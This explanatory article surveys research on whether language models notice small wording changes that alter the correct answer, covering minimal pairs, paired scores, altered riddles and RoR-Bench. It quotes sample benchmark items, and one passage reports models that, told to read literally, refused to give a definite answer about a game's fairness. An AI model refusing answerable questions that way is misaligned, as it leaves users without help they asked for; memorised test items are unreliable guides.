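# Do language models notice small differences that change the right answer?

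## What a decisive difference is and how paired tests detect it

People use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to read contracts, solve exam problems, write code and forecast events. In each of these tasks, changing one word or number can change the right answer, even when the two versions of the text look almost identical. Researchers test whether a model responds to such a change by giving it both versions and checking both answers.

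Two insurance policies differ by one word. One requires the policyholder to report a theft "within 30 days of the loss", the other "within 30 days of discovering the loss". A thief takes a bicycle from a storage unit on 1 March. The owner discovers the theft on 20 April and reports it on 5 May. The report is late under the first policy, which set a deadline of 31 March, but on time under the second, which allows until 20 May.

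A *decisive difference* is a small change in wording or data that changes the correct answer. A *harmless difference* is a change in wording that leaves the correct answer the same, such as "no later than 30 days after the loss" in place of "within 30 days of the loss". Whether a difference is decisive depends on the facts as well as the text. If the owner had walked in on the day of the theft, both policies would set the same deadline despite the extra word. A test therefore needs facts that give the two versions different correct answers, and somebody has to check that they do.

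A careful reader reacts to decisive differences and ignores harmless ones. A model can fail by giving the same answer to both policies when the answers should differ, or by giving different answers to two wordings that mean the same thing. Sensitivity alone is not enough, because in a yes-or-no task, a model that flipped its answer at every change of wording would respond to every decisive difference but also wrongly change its answer for every harmless one.

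### Minimal pairs and contrast sets

A *minimal pair* is two versions of a task that differ in one small respect and have different correct answers. The term comes from linguistics, where it means two words with different meanings that differ in a single sound, like "bat" and "pat". Such a pair proves that speakers of the language use that difference in sound to tell words apart. According to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), Marvin and Linzen applied the method to language models in 2018, starting with grammar, and a later benchmark, BLiMP, expanded it to 67,000 pairs. One BLiMP pair is "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

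Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, applied the idea to a wide range of tasks that have correct answers. They worried that people who write test questions fall into habits, which a model can exploit without doing the task. In DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, the most common answer to questions that begin "How many" is 2. To address this problem, they proposed *contrast sets*, which experts make by slightly editing existing test items, typically so that the correct answer changes. One item describes an astronaut who "followed a normal progression once she was picked". Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of the two events.

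The researchers wrote such edits by hand for ten datasets, without using a model, so that the edits would not cluster around one model's quirks. Adversarial examples are nearly the reverse, because the tester looks for an edit that changes the model's answer but not the correct one.

The models of 2020 did badly. LXMERT, which judged statements about pairs of photographs, scored 76.4% on the original test and 61.1% on the edited items, and it got every version right in only 30.1% of the sets. Harder questions do not fully explain such drops, because when the researchers took four of the other tests themselves, they scored between 0.4 and 6.8 points lower on edited items than on originals. Those models are long out of date, but testers still check whether a model gets every version right.

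Gardner and colleagues point out that failing a contrast set proves more than passing one, because nobody can write down every small edit that matters. Results also depend on who checks the pairs. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), removing the pairs that a language model judged to be bad raised the tested models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random did not change it. In one dataset, 112 pairs lacked support from human judges. The filter discarded 426 pairs, including only 85 of those 112. Many of the pairs it removed were acceptable to people but hard for models.

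### The paired score and its limits

The *paired score* is the share of minimal pairs in which a model gets both versions right. Average accuracy counts each version separately, so it can hide a complete failure to tell the versions apart. Suppose a model finds every bicycle claim late. It is right whenever the policy's deadline runs from the loss and wrong whenever it runs from discovery, so its average accuracy is 50% but its paired score is zero.

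*FormInv* (2026), a test built on mathematical statements, includes the same calculation. Always answering "true" scores 50% on balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracy on true items and the accuracy on false ones, but 0% on the false items alone. One false item is the claim that x² is greater than 0 for all real x, which fails at x = 0.

Real models can come close to this. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) built 480 pairs of dialogues in which two values compete and only a closing cue determines which one now applies. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model picked the right value in 43.4% of the dialogues, but got both dialogues right in only 2.7% of the pairs. It therefore got exactly one right in about 81% of the pairs, which is the pattern a fixed answer produces. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 84.2% by dialogue and 72.1% by pair. The two models differ by 41 points in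 average accuracy and by 69 points in paired score.

Separate accuracies for the two versions narrow the paired score down without settling it. Write *a* for accuracy on one version, *b* for accuracy on the other and *p* for the paired score. Then

$$\max(0,\; a+b-1) \;\le\; p \;\le\; \min(a,\; b).$$

The upper limit holds because a model cannot get both versions right more often than it gets either one right. The model gets one version wrong in a share 1 − *a* of the pairs and the other wrong in a share 1 − *b*. The lower limit is the case where no pair contains two failures, so the failures affect as many pairs as possible. They then affect (1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*) of the pairs, and the model gets both versions right in the remaining *a* + *b* − 1.

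To illustrate the range, suppose a model is tested on 100 pairs and gets 80 right in version A and 70 in version B, so it fails 20 in A and 30 in B.

- If the failures fall in 50 different pairs, 50 pairs remain with both versions right.
- If all 20 failures in A fall in pairs where B failed too, the failures spoil only 30 pairs, and 70 remain.

The same 75% average is thus consistent with any paired score from 50% to 70%. Pairing matters most for models of middling accuracy, because their possible paired scores vary most. A model that gets 50 right in each version can have a paired score anywhere from 0% to 50%, while one that gets 95 right in each must score between 90% and 95%.

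A score's position within the range is also informative. One program that Gardner and colleagues tested was a parser, which works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. The test was whether it could identify if a phrase attaches to a verb or a noun. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase attaches to "talks", and in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it attaches to "demanded". The parser got 64.7% of the original sentences and 46.0% of the edited ones right. If success on one were independent of success on the other, it would have got both right in about 30% of pairs, but it did so in only 17.3%. When it was right on one version, it was more likely to be wrong on the other. The researchers found that the parser tended to choose the same attachment for a given string of words and almost never changed it in response to the phrase that followed.

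The same arithmetic applies to harmless differences. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) prove that every value within the limits can occur. They also tested GPT-5-mini, with reasoning effort at its minimum, on descriptions of a queue given one pair of people at a time, in two equivalent wordings ("Amy is in front of Bob", "Bob is behind Amy"). Asked whether one person stood in front of another, the model scored 70.0% on one wording and 72.0% on the other. It got both wordings right in only 54.6% of cases, not far above the 50.4% expected if the two results were independent, so the similar scores make it look more stable than it was.

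### False alarms and harmless rewording

A *false alarm* is a report of a flaw or difference where there is none. A test made up only of flawed documents cannot reveal false alarms, and a model that flags everything gets a perfect score. Suppose 10 contracts out of 1,000 contain an altered deadline, and a model flags all 10 but also flags one in ten of the sound ones. Of its 109 warnings, 99 are false. Checking those 109 contracts may still be better than reading all 1,000, but a lawyer who finds nothing wrong nine times out of ten will soon stop looking closely. Minimal pairs guard against this because they pair each flawed document with a sound version, which the model must not flag if it is to score.

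Better detection can also bring more false alarms. The tool in *MARQ* (2026) gives language models systems-engineering knowledge and has them judge requirements, the statements that specify what a product must do. With the tool, GPT-5.6 Sol detected more faulty requirements but also flagged more sound ones, mainly on criteria that require context, such as whether a requirement is needed. Claude Opus 5's average rate of false flags fell from 0.59 to 0.30 for ambiguity but rose from 0.02 to 0.22 for incorrectness.

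A related fault is changing an answer when a question is reworded but its meaning stays the same. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) measured this in 23 models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. They reworded the questions of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects. One version replaced words with synonyms, and another kept the words but changed the sentence structure, for example from active to passive. Synonyms lowered the models' scores by 7.72 percentage points on average, and new sentence structure lowered them by 1.64. GPT-5-mini's score fell 9.3 points with synonyms, from 80.0%.

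The larger figure probably overstates the fault, because some of the rewordings made the correct answer harder to recognize. In one of the paper's own examples, the correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changes from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities", which is not an established term. A student who knew Maslow's work might hesitate too. The larger models also lost more points on this exam than the smaller ones, which fits this explanation, since removing a term would have little effect on the score of a model that had not learned it. The 1.64 points are the safer estimate of how much rewording alone hurt these models.

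*Reasoning mode*, in which a model writes out its working before it answers, can remove much of this instability. On Jiang and Zhai's questions about queues of up to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 gave matching answers to the two wordings in 79.2% of pairs without reasoning and in 99.4% at high effort. But in a separate batch that used queues of 2,048 people and distributed the rewordings differently, the figure at high effort was 67.0%.

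*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) combines harmless and decisive differences in one score. It makes small edits to items from six tasks. Some edits are harmless, like "dogs are loved by everyone" for "everyone loves dogs", and some can be decisive, like "no one loves dogs". For the four classification tasks, people labelled the edited texts without seeing the original labels, so the correct answers matched the new meaning. A model counts as unstable on an item if it gets one version right and the other wrong, in either order. Negation caused especially high instability. On some tests, the reasoning models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, were less stable than models without reasoning, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. A model that gets both versions wrong counts as perfectly stable, so the score means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

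### Noticing, using and reporting

To reply usefully, a model must notice the decisive word, apply it, and report that the answer depends on it, and it can fail at any one of these steps. It may miss the word "discovering". It may notice the word, and even quote it, but still count the 30 days from the date of the theft. Or it may work out the right deadline but answer only "claim valid", without mentioning that the outcome depends on one word, which a claims handler who expected the usual wording would want to know.

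In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured whether chatbots noticed a false detail in a question separately from how they answered it. They wrote multiple-choice questions about BBC news stories from February 2026, altering one detail in each question. One story described the nine victims of an avalanche, but the question asked about the six survivors and included the description of the victims among the options. The chatbots could search the web and could answer that the information was insufficient. A chatbot counted as noticing the false detail if it flagged or corrected it in its reasoning.

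Claude 4.5 Sonnet noticed the false detail in 78 of 100 questions but answered only 46 correctly, so in at least 32 it noticed the detail and still answered wrongly. Grok 4, by contrast, noticed it in 59 and answered 70 correctly, so at least 11 of its correct answers came without any sign that it had noticed. GPT-5 noticed it in 36 and answered 19 correctly. A hundred questions per model is a small sample, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

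A model can also encode information without using it. Dokme and Heck trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of eight models. The classifiers could identify a value from the activations at the point in the dialogue where the user stated it in 96% to 99% of cases. When the same models had to produce such a value three or more turns later, they got it right in only 47% to 61% of cases.

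Correct answers to both versions don't fully show how the model reached them. Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, compared the probabilities that four small open models gave to each word in minimal pairs of sentences. In two grammar tasks from BLiMP, the deciding words accounted for at most half of the total shift in the models' predictions. The researchers infer that the models rely partly on other cues. That inference is weaker than it sounds, because the deciding words are the only difference between the two sentences and must therefore have caused the shifts elsewhere too.

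A paired score depends only on the answers, so whether a model reports the difference must be measured separately. A reply that explains the decisive word scores the same as one that never mentions it if both give the same answer. Some newer tests therefore grade the explanation as well. For example, *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) uses pairs of engineering problems and scores noticing a flaw separately from reporting it.

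## Riddles with the trick removed

A well-known riddle appears on many web pages, usually with its solution, so a language model's training data often contains both. If someone changes a few words to remove the trick, the right answer changes too. A model makes a *familiar-answer error* when it responds to the altered riddle with the answer to the original.

*Misguided Attention* (cpldcpu, 2024), an early public collection of altered riddles and puzzles, contains dozens of examples, many sent in by readers. One asks whether to divert a runaway trolley away from five dead people and towards a living one. Another asks how to measure exactly 4 litres with a 6-litre and a 12-litre jug, which is impossible because filling, emptying and pouring between these jugs always leaves a multiple of 6 litres in each. According to cpldcpu, many models answered the original puzzle instead, although results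 improved over time, especially after OpenAI's o1 models began to reason before answering. The collection lacks the controls of an experiment, and because it is public, later models may have trained on it.

### Models and people on the same riddles

For a controlled experiment in *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that a literal answer was enough. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, as expected after a one-night stay.

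The fishing pair is harder to work out. In the original, two fathers and two sons catch 3 fish, and one father says that they will have one each. Three fish are too few for four people, so one man must be both a father and a son. The party is a grandfather, his son and his grandson. In the altered version they catch 4 fish, which is enough for four separate people to have one each. The reader no longer has a reason to count anybody twice, and the expected answer is that there are four people.

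The researchers gave all 60 items to nine models, ten times each, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. They also gave 100 adults at Princeton University six items each, three genuine and three altered, to answer on paper with no time limit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models' answers, and its grades closely matched those of a person who independently graded 240 of them.

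The models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones, while people got 50.5% of the genuine riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones. Overall accuracy alone would have hidden this difference, because it was almost equal, at 67.9% for the models and 65.8% for the people.

The models also differed greatly from each other. The last column of the table comes from a separate memory test, described below.

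| Model | Genuine riddles right | Altered riddles right | Genuine riddles recalled almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
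| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |

Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the genuine riddles and worst on the altered ones. Its two accuracies imply a paired score between 32.3% and 34.6%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's imply one between 82.0% and 86.0%. The order in the middle of the table is less certain because there were only 30 riddles, and asking each one ten times does not make up for that.

The researchers also classified each answer by whether it relied on an inventive reading of the riddle, such as a pun or a hidden family relationship, or a literal one. Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% used an inventive reading. This figure can include more than familiar answers, since a model can also invent a new trick. People's mistakes were more mixed, and 57.6% of their wrong answers to genuine riddles came from a literal reading.

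The models responded partly to the edits. They used an inventive reading for 82.7% of the genuine riddles and 49.7% of the altered ones. People adjusted more: their rate fell from 63.3% to 11.6%.

One weakness of the comparison with people is that most participants apparently did not know the riddles, and the researchers excluded the eight answers from those who did. Somebody who has never heard that the horse is called Sunday cannot give that answer from memory. People who know a routine sometimes apply it where it no longer fits, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect, and cpldcpu also compares the models' errors to this effect. The experiment shows only that the models made an error that newcomers to the riddles mostly avoided. A fairer comparison would use people who know the original riddles well.

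### Memory of the original

To find out whether memory caused the errors, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of the words of each genuine riddle, asked it to continue word for word, and scored how closely the continuation matched the real text. They chose 40% after a pilot in which the first 20% was often too short to identify the riddle, while the first 60% left little except a stock ending such as "How is that possible?", which a model could guess.

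All nine models gave an almost word-for-word completion of the riddle whose answer is an echo, and six did so for the one whose answer is a map. There were other riddles that no model could complete. Models that recalled more riddles also solved more of the genuine ones.

The better a model recalled a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. A rise of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.43 on the original and by 0.76 on the altered version. For a model with a 50% chance of solving an altered riddle, that would mean a fall to about 43%. The analysis allowed for some riddles being harder and some models being better overall.

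This effect is modest next to the 34-point gap. The true effect of memory could be larger, since a model can learn a riddle's trick without memorizing its exact wording. Qwen3.5, for instance, produced close paraphrases of many riddles but only one near-exact copy. Still, memory does not make the error inevitable, since Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and got 86.0% of the altered ones right.

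A correlation like this cannot rule out other causes. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation more directly by keeping the logic of an altered puzzle and replacing its story. They first made "unpuzzles" by editing 97 well-known puzzles by hand so that the answers were obvious.

One of the original riddles has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The task is to decide whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, because the three counts always leave different remainders when divided by 3. The remainders start as 1, 0 and 2. Each meeting takes one from two of the counts and adds two to the third, and adding two changes the remainder in the same way as taking one away. All three remainders therefore shift together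 and stay different. If every chameleon had the same colour, the other two counts would both be zero, so their remainders would be equal.

The altered puzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple one can now meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 are maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes, but it reworked the remainder argument from the original puzzle and never mentioned the simple pairing.

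All ten models did worse on the easy versions than on the hard originals. GPT-4o's score fell from 75.3% to 19.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 93.8% to 62.9%, and o3's from 87.6% to 74.2%. Four people graded the answers and found that 22 of o1's 97 answers were wrong and followed the original solution almost exactly.

The researchers then rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles with a new story. The chameleons became football fans, and when fans of two different teams meet, both switch to a third team. All nine models in this comparison scored higher with the new story. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 55% to 66%. The models could therefore do more of the reasoning than their scores on the familiar story suggested. This is better evidence for the memory explanation than the correlation in the riddle experiment.

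The control is imperfect because o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash drafted the new stories, and text written by a language model may be easier for language models to follow. People then checked and edited the drafts. o3's score rose only from 75% to 80%, or about three of the 64 puzzles. It had scored 73% on the originals of those puzzles, so it had no deficit to explain on this subset.

### When it is reasonable to expect a trick

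Almost every question phrased like a riddle contains a trick, so a model that looks for one could be making a sensible inference from experience. Fascendini and colleagues respond to this objection by arguing that the models do not check whether the content calls for a trick, and that this is true whether the behavior is called pattern matching or rational inference.

The reply goes a little too far, because the models used far fewer inventive readings on the altered riddles. But the objection also leaves out a step. Past riddles are a reason to expect a trick before reading the question, but the question's wording should then change that expectation. How much it should change depends on how often people mistype riddles.

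Suppose that of every 100 people who ask about the cowboy, 99 mean the classic riddle and one means the altered version. The two days must match in the classic riddle, so someone who meant it would write "Monday" only by mistake. If one in 1,000 of them made that mistake, the 99 would write "Monday" about 0.1 times on average, against once for the person who meant the altered version. The odds would then be about ten to one that the question has no trick, even though the classic riddle is far more common. If one in 50 made the mistake, the 99 would write "Monday" about twice, and the classic riddle would be the better guess.

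Expecting a trick is therefore easiest to defend when the edit looks like a mistake. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025), which includes 149 altered versions of 25 well-known puzzles, has a good example. In the original puzzle, three ants at the corners of a triangle each pick a direction at random. They avoid a collision only if all go clockwise or all go anticlockwise, which covers 2 of the 8 possible patterns, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the altered version, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they all go the same way and the chance of a collision is 0.

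GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4. One of the three explanations included the explicit assumption that the phrase meant "randomly pick a direction". Many human readers would make the same correction, since nobody can pick at random from a single option. This defence is much weaker for an altered riddle in which three girls carry three umbrellas on a rainy walk, because that wording is not a likely typo.

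Even when a slip is likely, the most useful reply mentions the difference and answers both versions. The researchers could not credit such a reply in the riddle experiment, because they asked for one definitive answer and excluded answers that mixed the two kinds of reasoning.

### Altered riddles with two valid answers

Removing a trick does not always make the inventive answer wrong. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept one answer per riddle, but found while grading that some had more. The cowboy who leaves on Monday could still own a horse called Sunday. In the genuine riddle, he could have arrived just after midnight on Sunday and left later that morning. The researchers therefore listed acceptable alternatives and used that list for their main results. The main finding holds under both grading rules. Under the original rule, people scored 36.7% on genuine riddles and 77.4%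 on altered ones, and the models' gap was slightly wider than under the new rule.

The list still leaves out some defensible answers. For the party that catches 4 fish, the only accepted answer is four people. But the party could also be three people, a grandfather, father and son, who have one fish each and take the fourth home, since the father says only that the catch is enough for everyone. Three is a worse answer because it assumes a family relationship that the riddle doesn't require and leaves a fish over, but it doesn't contradict the text. For another altered riddle, about when Christmas ends, the accepted answer is 25 December, although in many churches the season runs into January.

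Items like these can explain only part of the 34-point gap. Each of the 30 altered riddles is worth 3.3 points, so about ten would have to be completely unfair to produce all of it. Most of the other riddles are clear, such as one that offers a choice between an empty room, an assassin and a lion that has not eaten for three days.

### Altered puzzles in reasoning mode

The main limit of the riddle experiment is that it shows little about the effect of reasoning mode. Fascendini and colleagues state that no response used it. They switched it off for Qwen3.5 because its long answers kept running into a time limit, and left the other models at their default settings. But Malek and colleagues class Gemini 2.5 Pro as a thinking model, so the two Gemini Pro models may have reasoned before answering. If they did, reasoning could help explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's 86.0%, but it was clearly not enough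 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got 47.0%.

Reasoning mode could plausibly help a model notice that the cowboy leaves on a different day, but it could also lead the model to reason its way into ignoring the change. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports many cases where models reasoned their way into ignoring a stated condition. One puzzle adapts Fibonacci's rabbit problem, in which each pair produces a new pair every month once it is mature, so the number of pairs grows 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. In the altered version, the first pair is "permanently infertile", so the number stays at one. A reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial, decided that the rabbits must be temporarily infertile, and calculated the Fibonacci numbers anyway. A model without reasoning answered correctly.

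Their test has 164 questions. Eighty are altered versions of ten classic puzzles. The other 84 are competition mathematics problems with an unusual added condition: 34 from AIME, an American contest for strong school students, and 50 from MATH500, a standard set of competition problems. A language model proposed five variants of each mathematics problem, a second model filtered them, and a person checked what remained. (RoR-Bench, in the next section, also alters the conditions of familiar problems.)

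Four of the models can run with reasoning mode on or off, so each can be compared with itself. The table gives their accuracy without reasoning and then with it, averaged over 16 attempts at each question.

| Model | Altered puzzles | Altered AIME | Altered MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% → 37.2% | 43.4% → 29.6% | 47.1% → 30.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% → 38.0% | 42.7% → 20.8% | 53.5% → 23.3% |
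| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% → 65.6% | 52.2% → 46.1% | 49.8% → 48.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% → 52.8% | 50.7% → 46.7% | 36.0% → 32.0% |

Accuracy fell in all twelve comparisons. The Qwen models' accuracy fell by a lot in all of their comparisons, and Claude's fell by a lot on the puzzles. The other drops are small enough that they could be due to chance.

Jang and colleagues also tried to separate noticing a condition from using it. They had a language model judge whether the first 15 paragraphs of each answer reflected the altered problem. On the puzzles, Qwen3-32B passed this check in 96% of its answers with reasoning and 84% without. Among the answers that passed, 38% were right with reasoning and 74% without. With reasoning, the model apparently noticed the condition more often but then used it less. The written working supports this account, since the condition is sometimes dismissed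 there as a typing or translation error. The 96% may overstate how often the model noticed the condition, because any resemblance to one step of the correct solution was enough to pass.

If some of the failures occur because the model treats the change as a typing error, telling it that there is no error should help. The researchers tried three such hints on Qwen3-32B. The best one raised its accuracy from 29.6% to 42.7% on the altered AIME problems and from 30.6% to 40.5% on the altered MATH500 problems, with no loss on the originals. Gains of about 13 and 10 points are substantial for one added instruction, although the paper presents the hints as largely ineffective. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also raised the accuracy of five small open models, by 4.7 to 10.1 points, with a prompt that forbids assumptions and outside knowledge.

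Cutting the reasoning short is a worse remedy. When Jang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-32B after 2,000 tokens (word fragments), its accuracy rose to 51.5% on the altered AIME problems but fell from 72.8% to 28.7% on the originals. More reasoning can also help. OpenAI's o4-mini improved from 26.5% to 38.5% on the altered MATH500 problems when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to high.

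The mathematics scores need some caution, because three of the six altered problems printed in the paper have faulty answer keys. One key lists *x* = −1 as a solution of an equation in which that value makes a denominator zero. Another problem uses each digit from 1 to 9 once and asks for the smallest positive value of a fraction. Its numerator is the difference between two products of three digits, and those six digits must be consecutive. The key gives 1/36, but

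$$\frac{1\cdot 5\cdot 6-2\cdot 3\cdot 4}{7\cdot 8\cdot 9}=\frac{6}{504}=\frac{1}{84}$$

meets the same conditions and is smaller. The third problem asks for the least value of a sum in which one number can be anything above 1, so no least value exists.

Faults like these could make reasoning mode look worse than it is, since a model that works carefully is more likely to find the correct answer and be marked wrong. Six problems are too few to tell how common the faults are. The puzzles are better evidence because they are simpler and show the largest drops, although the 80 questions are not fully independent because they are built on only ten puzzles.

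Other results from 2025 look more favourable to reasoning. On the 149 altered puzzles of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, o3 got 59.7% right and GPT-4o 29.5%. o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o solved 3 that o3 missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Flash by 58.4% to 48.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4 beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 54.4% to 46.3%. The researchers call one model in each pair "thinking" and the other "non-thinking", but the two are different models. The winner may be more capable in general, so these results don't show that reasoning caused the gains.

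The same problem affects the unpuzzles, where o3 and o1 did far better than GPT-4o. The most closely matched pair there is Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking variant, and the Thinking variant did worse. On the 64 puzzles with short answers, Malek and colleagues measured 36% for the Thinking variant and 53% for the ordinary model. On the versions with new stories, the scores were 48% and 70%, so the Thinking variant seems to have been worse at easy puzzles in general, whether or not it remembered the originals.

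The 2025 results suggest that the effect of reasoning mode depends on how the developer trained the model. It seriously hurt the performance of the Qwen3 models but barely hurt that of Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* also found that longer reasoning made Claude models more distracted by irrelevant information. OpenAI's o-series models resisted distraction but relied too heavily on how a problem was framed, which is the fault that altered riddles expose.

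Evidence from 2026 is indirect. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense trick questions, found that extended thinking helped with questions about social intent but hurt with some others, where a model's first answer was right and further thinking led it to a wrong one. In everyday speech "some" usually implies "not all", but in logic it does not. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) found that reasoning pushed models towards the logical reading. Reading literally ought to help with altered riddles, though nobody has shown that this habit carries over from single words to whole stories.

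There appears to be no published test of altered riddles on late-2026 models with reasoning mode on. The closest recent result is *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on the same 255 ordinary puzzles written by people. The best model, GPT-6.1, solved 74.8%, and 17 puzzles were not solved by any model. The test included no altered versions of these puzzles, so the score cannot show whether GPT-6.1 would notice a small change that alters the answer.

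## Mathematics and medical exam questions with one changed condition

A school mathematics exercise usually has a standard method, which textbooks and websites repeat many times with different names and numbers. Changing one condition can make that method give the wrong answer or leave the exercise with no answer. A model can then go wrong by recognizing the type of exercise and applying the usual method, even if it hasn't memorized the exact exercise.

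### Simple problems in RoR-Bench

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Recitation over Reasoning* with RoR-Bench, a set of simple problems in Chinese released in April 2025. Seventeen people collected the problems, mostly from brain teasers on blogs and puzzles for children, and changed the wording of each as little as possible. Each altered problem had to require a completely different solution, so changing only the numbers was not enough. Moderators then checked the pairs for errors and ambiguity. The set has 158 pairs of text problems, about half of them mathematical, and 57 pairs of questions about images.

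One pair of questions asks how long two cars take to meet if they leave cities 300 km apart at the same moment, one at 60 km/h and the other at 70 km/h. In the original they drive towards each other, so the gap closes at 130 km/h and they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version they drive away from each other and never meet. OpenAI's o1 failed the altered version in both Chinese and an English translation. The Chinese wording is clear, but the translation has the cars "travel in the opposite directions", which is also true of cars driving towards each other, so the English failure is weaker evidence.

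The table shows some of the models' average accuracy over five attempts at the text problems, as graded by GPT-4o. The last two columns show the effect of a notice in the prompt, described below.

| Model | Original | Altered | Original with notice | Altered with notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 86.2% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 86.1% | 26.3% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 86.0% | 24.9% | 87.1% | 31.0% |
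| GPT-4.5 Preview | 80.9% | 26.6% | 79.0% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9% | 20.9% | 44.4% | 31.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 80.0% | 25.1% | 79.2% | 29.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 26.8% | 72.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning | 81.9% | 23.8% | 79.4% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.7% | 21.4% | 61.8% | 27.5% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 52 points across all the models. No model got more than 30% of the altered problems right. o1 did best, and its two scores imply a paired score between 16% and 30%. Reasoning mode helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash with the original problems but made little difference on the altered ones.

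Some of the altered problems have no solution, such as which way the smoke of an electric locomotive drifts on a windy day. Models did especially badly on these 32 problems, with o1 getting 13.8% right and DeepSeek-R1 3.1%. But these problems account for little of the overall drop, since leaving them out would raise o1's score on the altered problems only from 30% to about 34%.

The average drop was smaller on the image questions, at 35 points, but some models fell much further. GPT-4.5 Preview, for example, fell from 91.2% to 17.9%. One picture shows a stack of identical shaded diamonds. A well-known illusion makes the stack as a whole seem to get darker from top to bottom, while each diamond gets darker from bottom to top. Replacing "overall" with "each" in the question therefore changes the answer. Yan and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models tended to name the famous illusion first,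 and suggested that this made them more likely to miss details of the question.

*BrokenMath* (2025) applies a similar idea to proofs. GPT-5-mini turned recent mathematical problems into plausible but false theorems, and an expert refined or discarded them, leaving 501. Some ask for a proof that a player can force a win from a position that is actually lost. Someone who knows the original problem and its solution should easily see what is wrong, so remembering the original ought to help here, whereas with altered riddles it was associated with more errors.

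### Warnings and examples in the prompt

To test whether the models were treating the changed conditions as typing errors, Yan and colleagues added a notice that the problem was guaranteed to be correct and should be taken literally. The notice did not mention that the problem might differ from a familiar one.

It raised accuracy on the altered problems by about 5 points on average and lowered accuracy on the originals by about 3, but the effect varied widely between models. o1 and Gemini 2.0 Pro both gained 11 points on the altered problems, but o1 lost nothing on the originals while Gemini 2.0 Pro lost 37 points. Models often became too strict about wording. For instance, when asked whether a game was fair, they questioned what "fair" meant and refused to give a definite answer, which can be as unhelpful to a user as missing a changed condition.

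The researchers also put solved examples in the prompt and reported results for nine representative models. Including another altered problem from the set with its solution raised accuracy on the altered problems by 3.8 points on average, and including five raised it by 10.3.

Showing the original version of the problem with its solution raised accuracy by 5.2 points, or by 12.5 points when combined with the notice. o1 reached 49.4% this way, the best result of any method but far below its 86.1% on the originals. The prompt included both versions, so the models could have found the difference by comparing them. But it presented the original as an example, which may have encouraged the models to copy its method.

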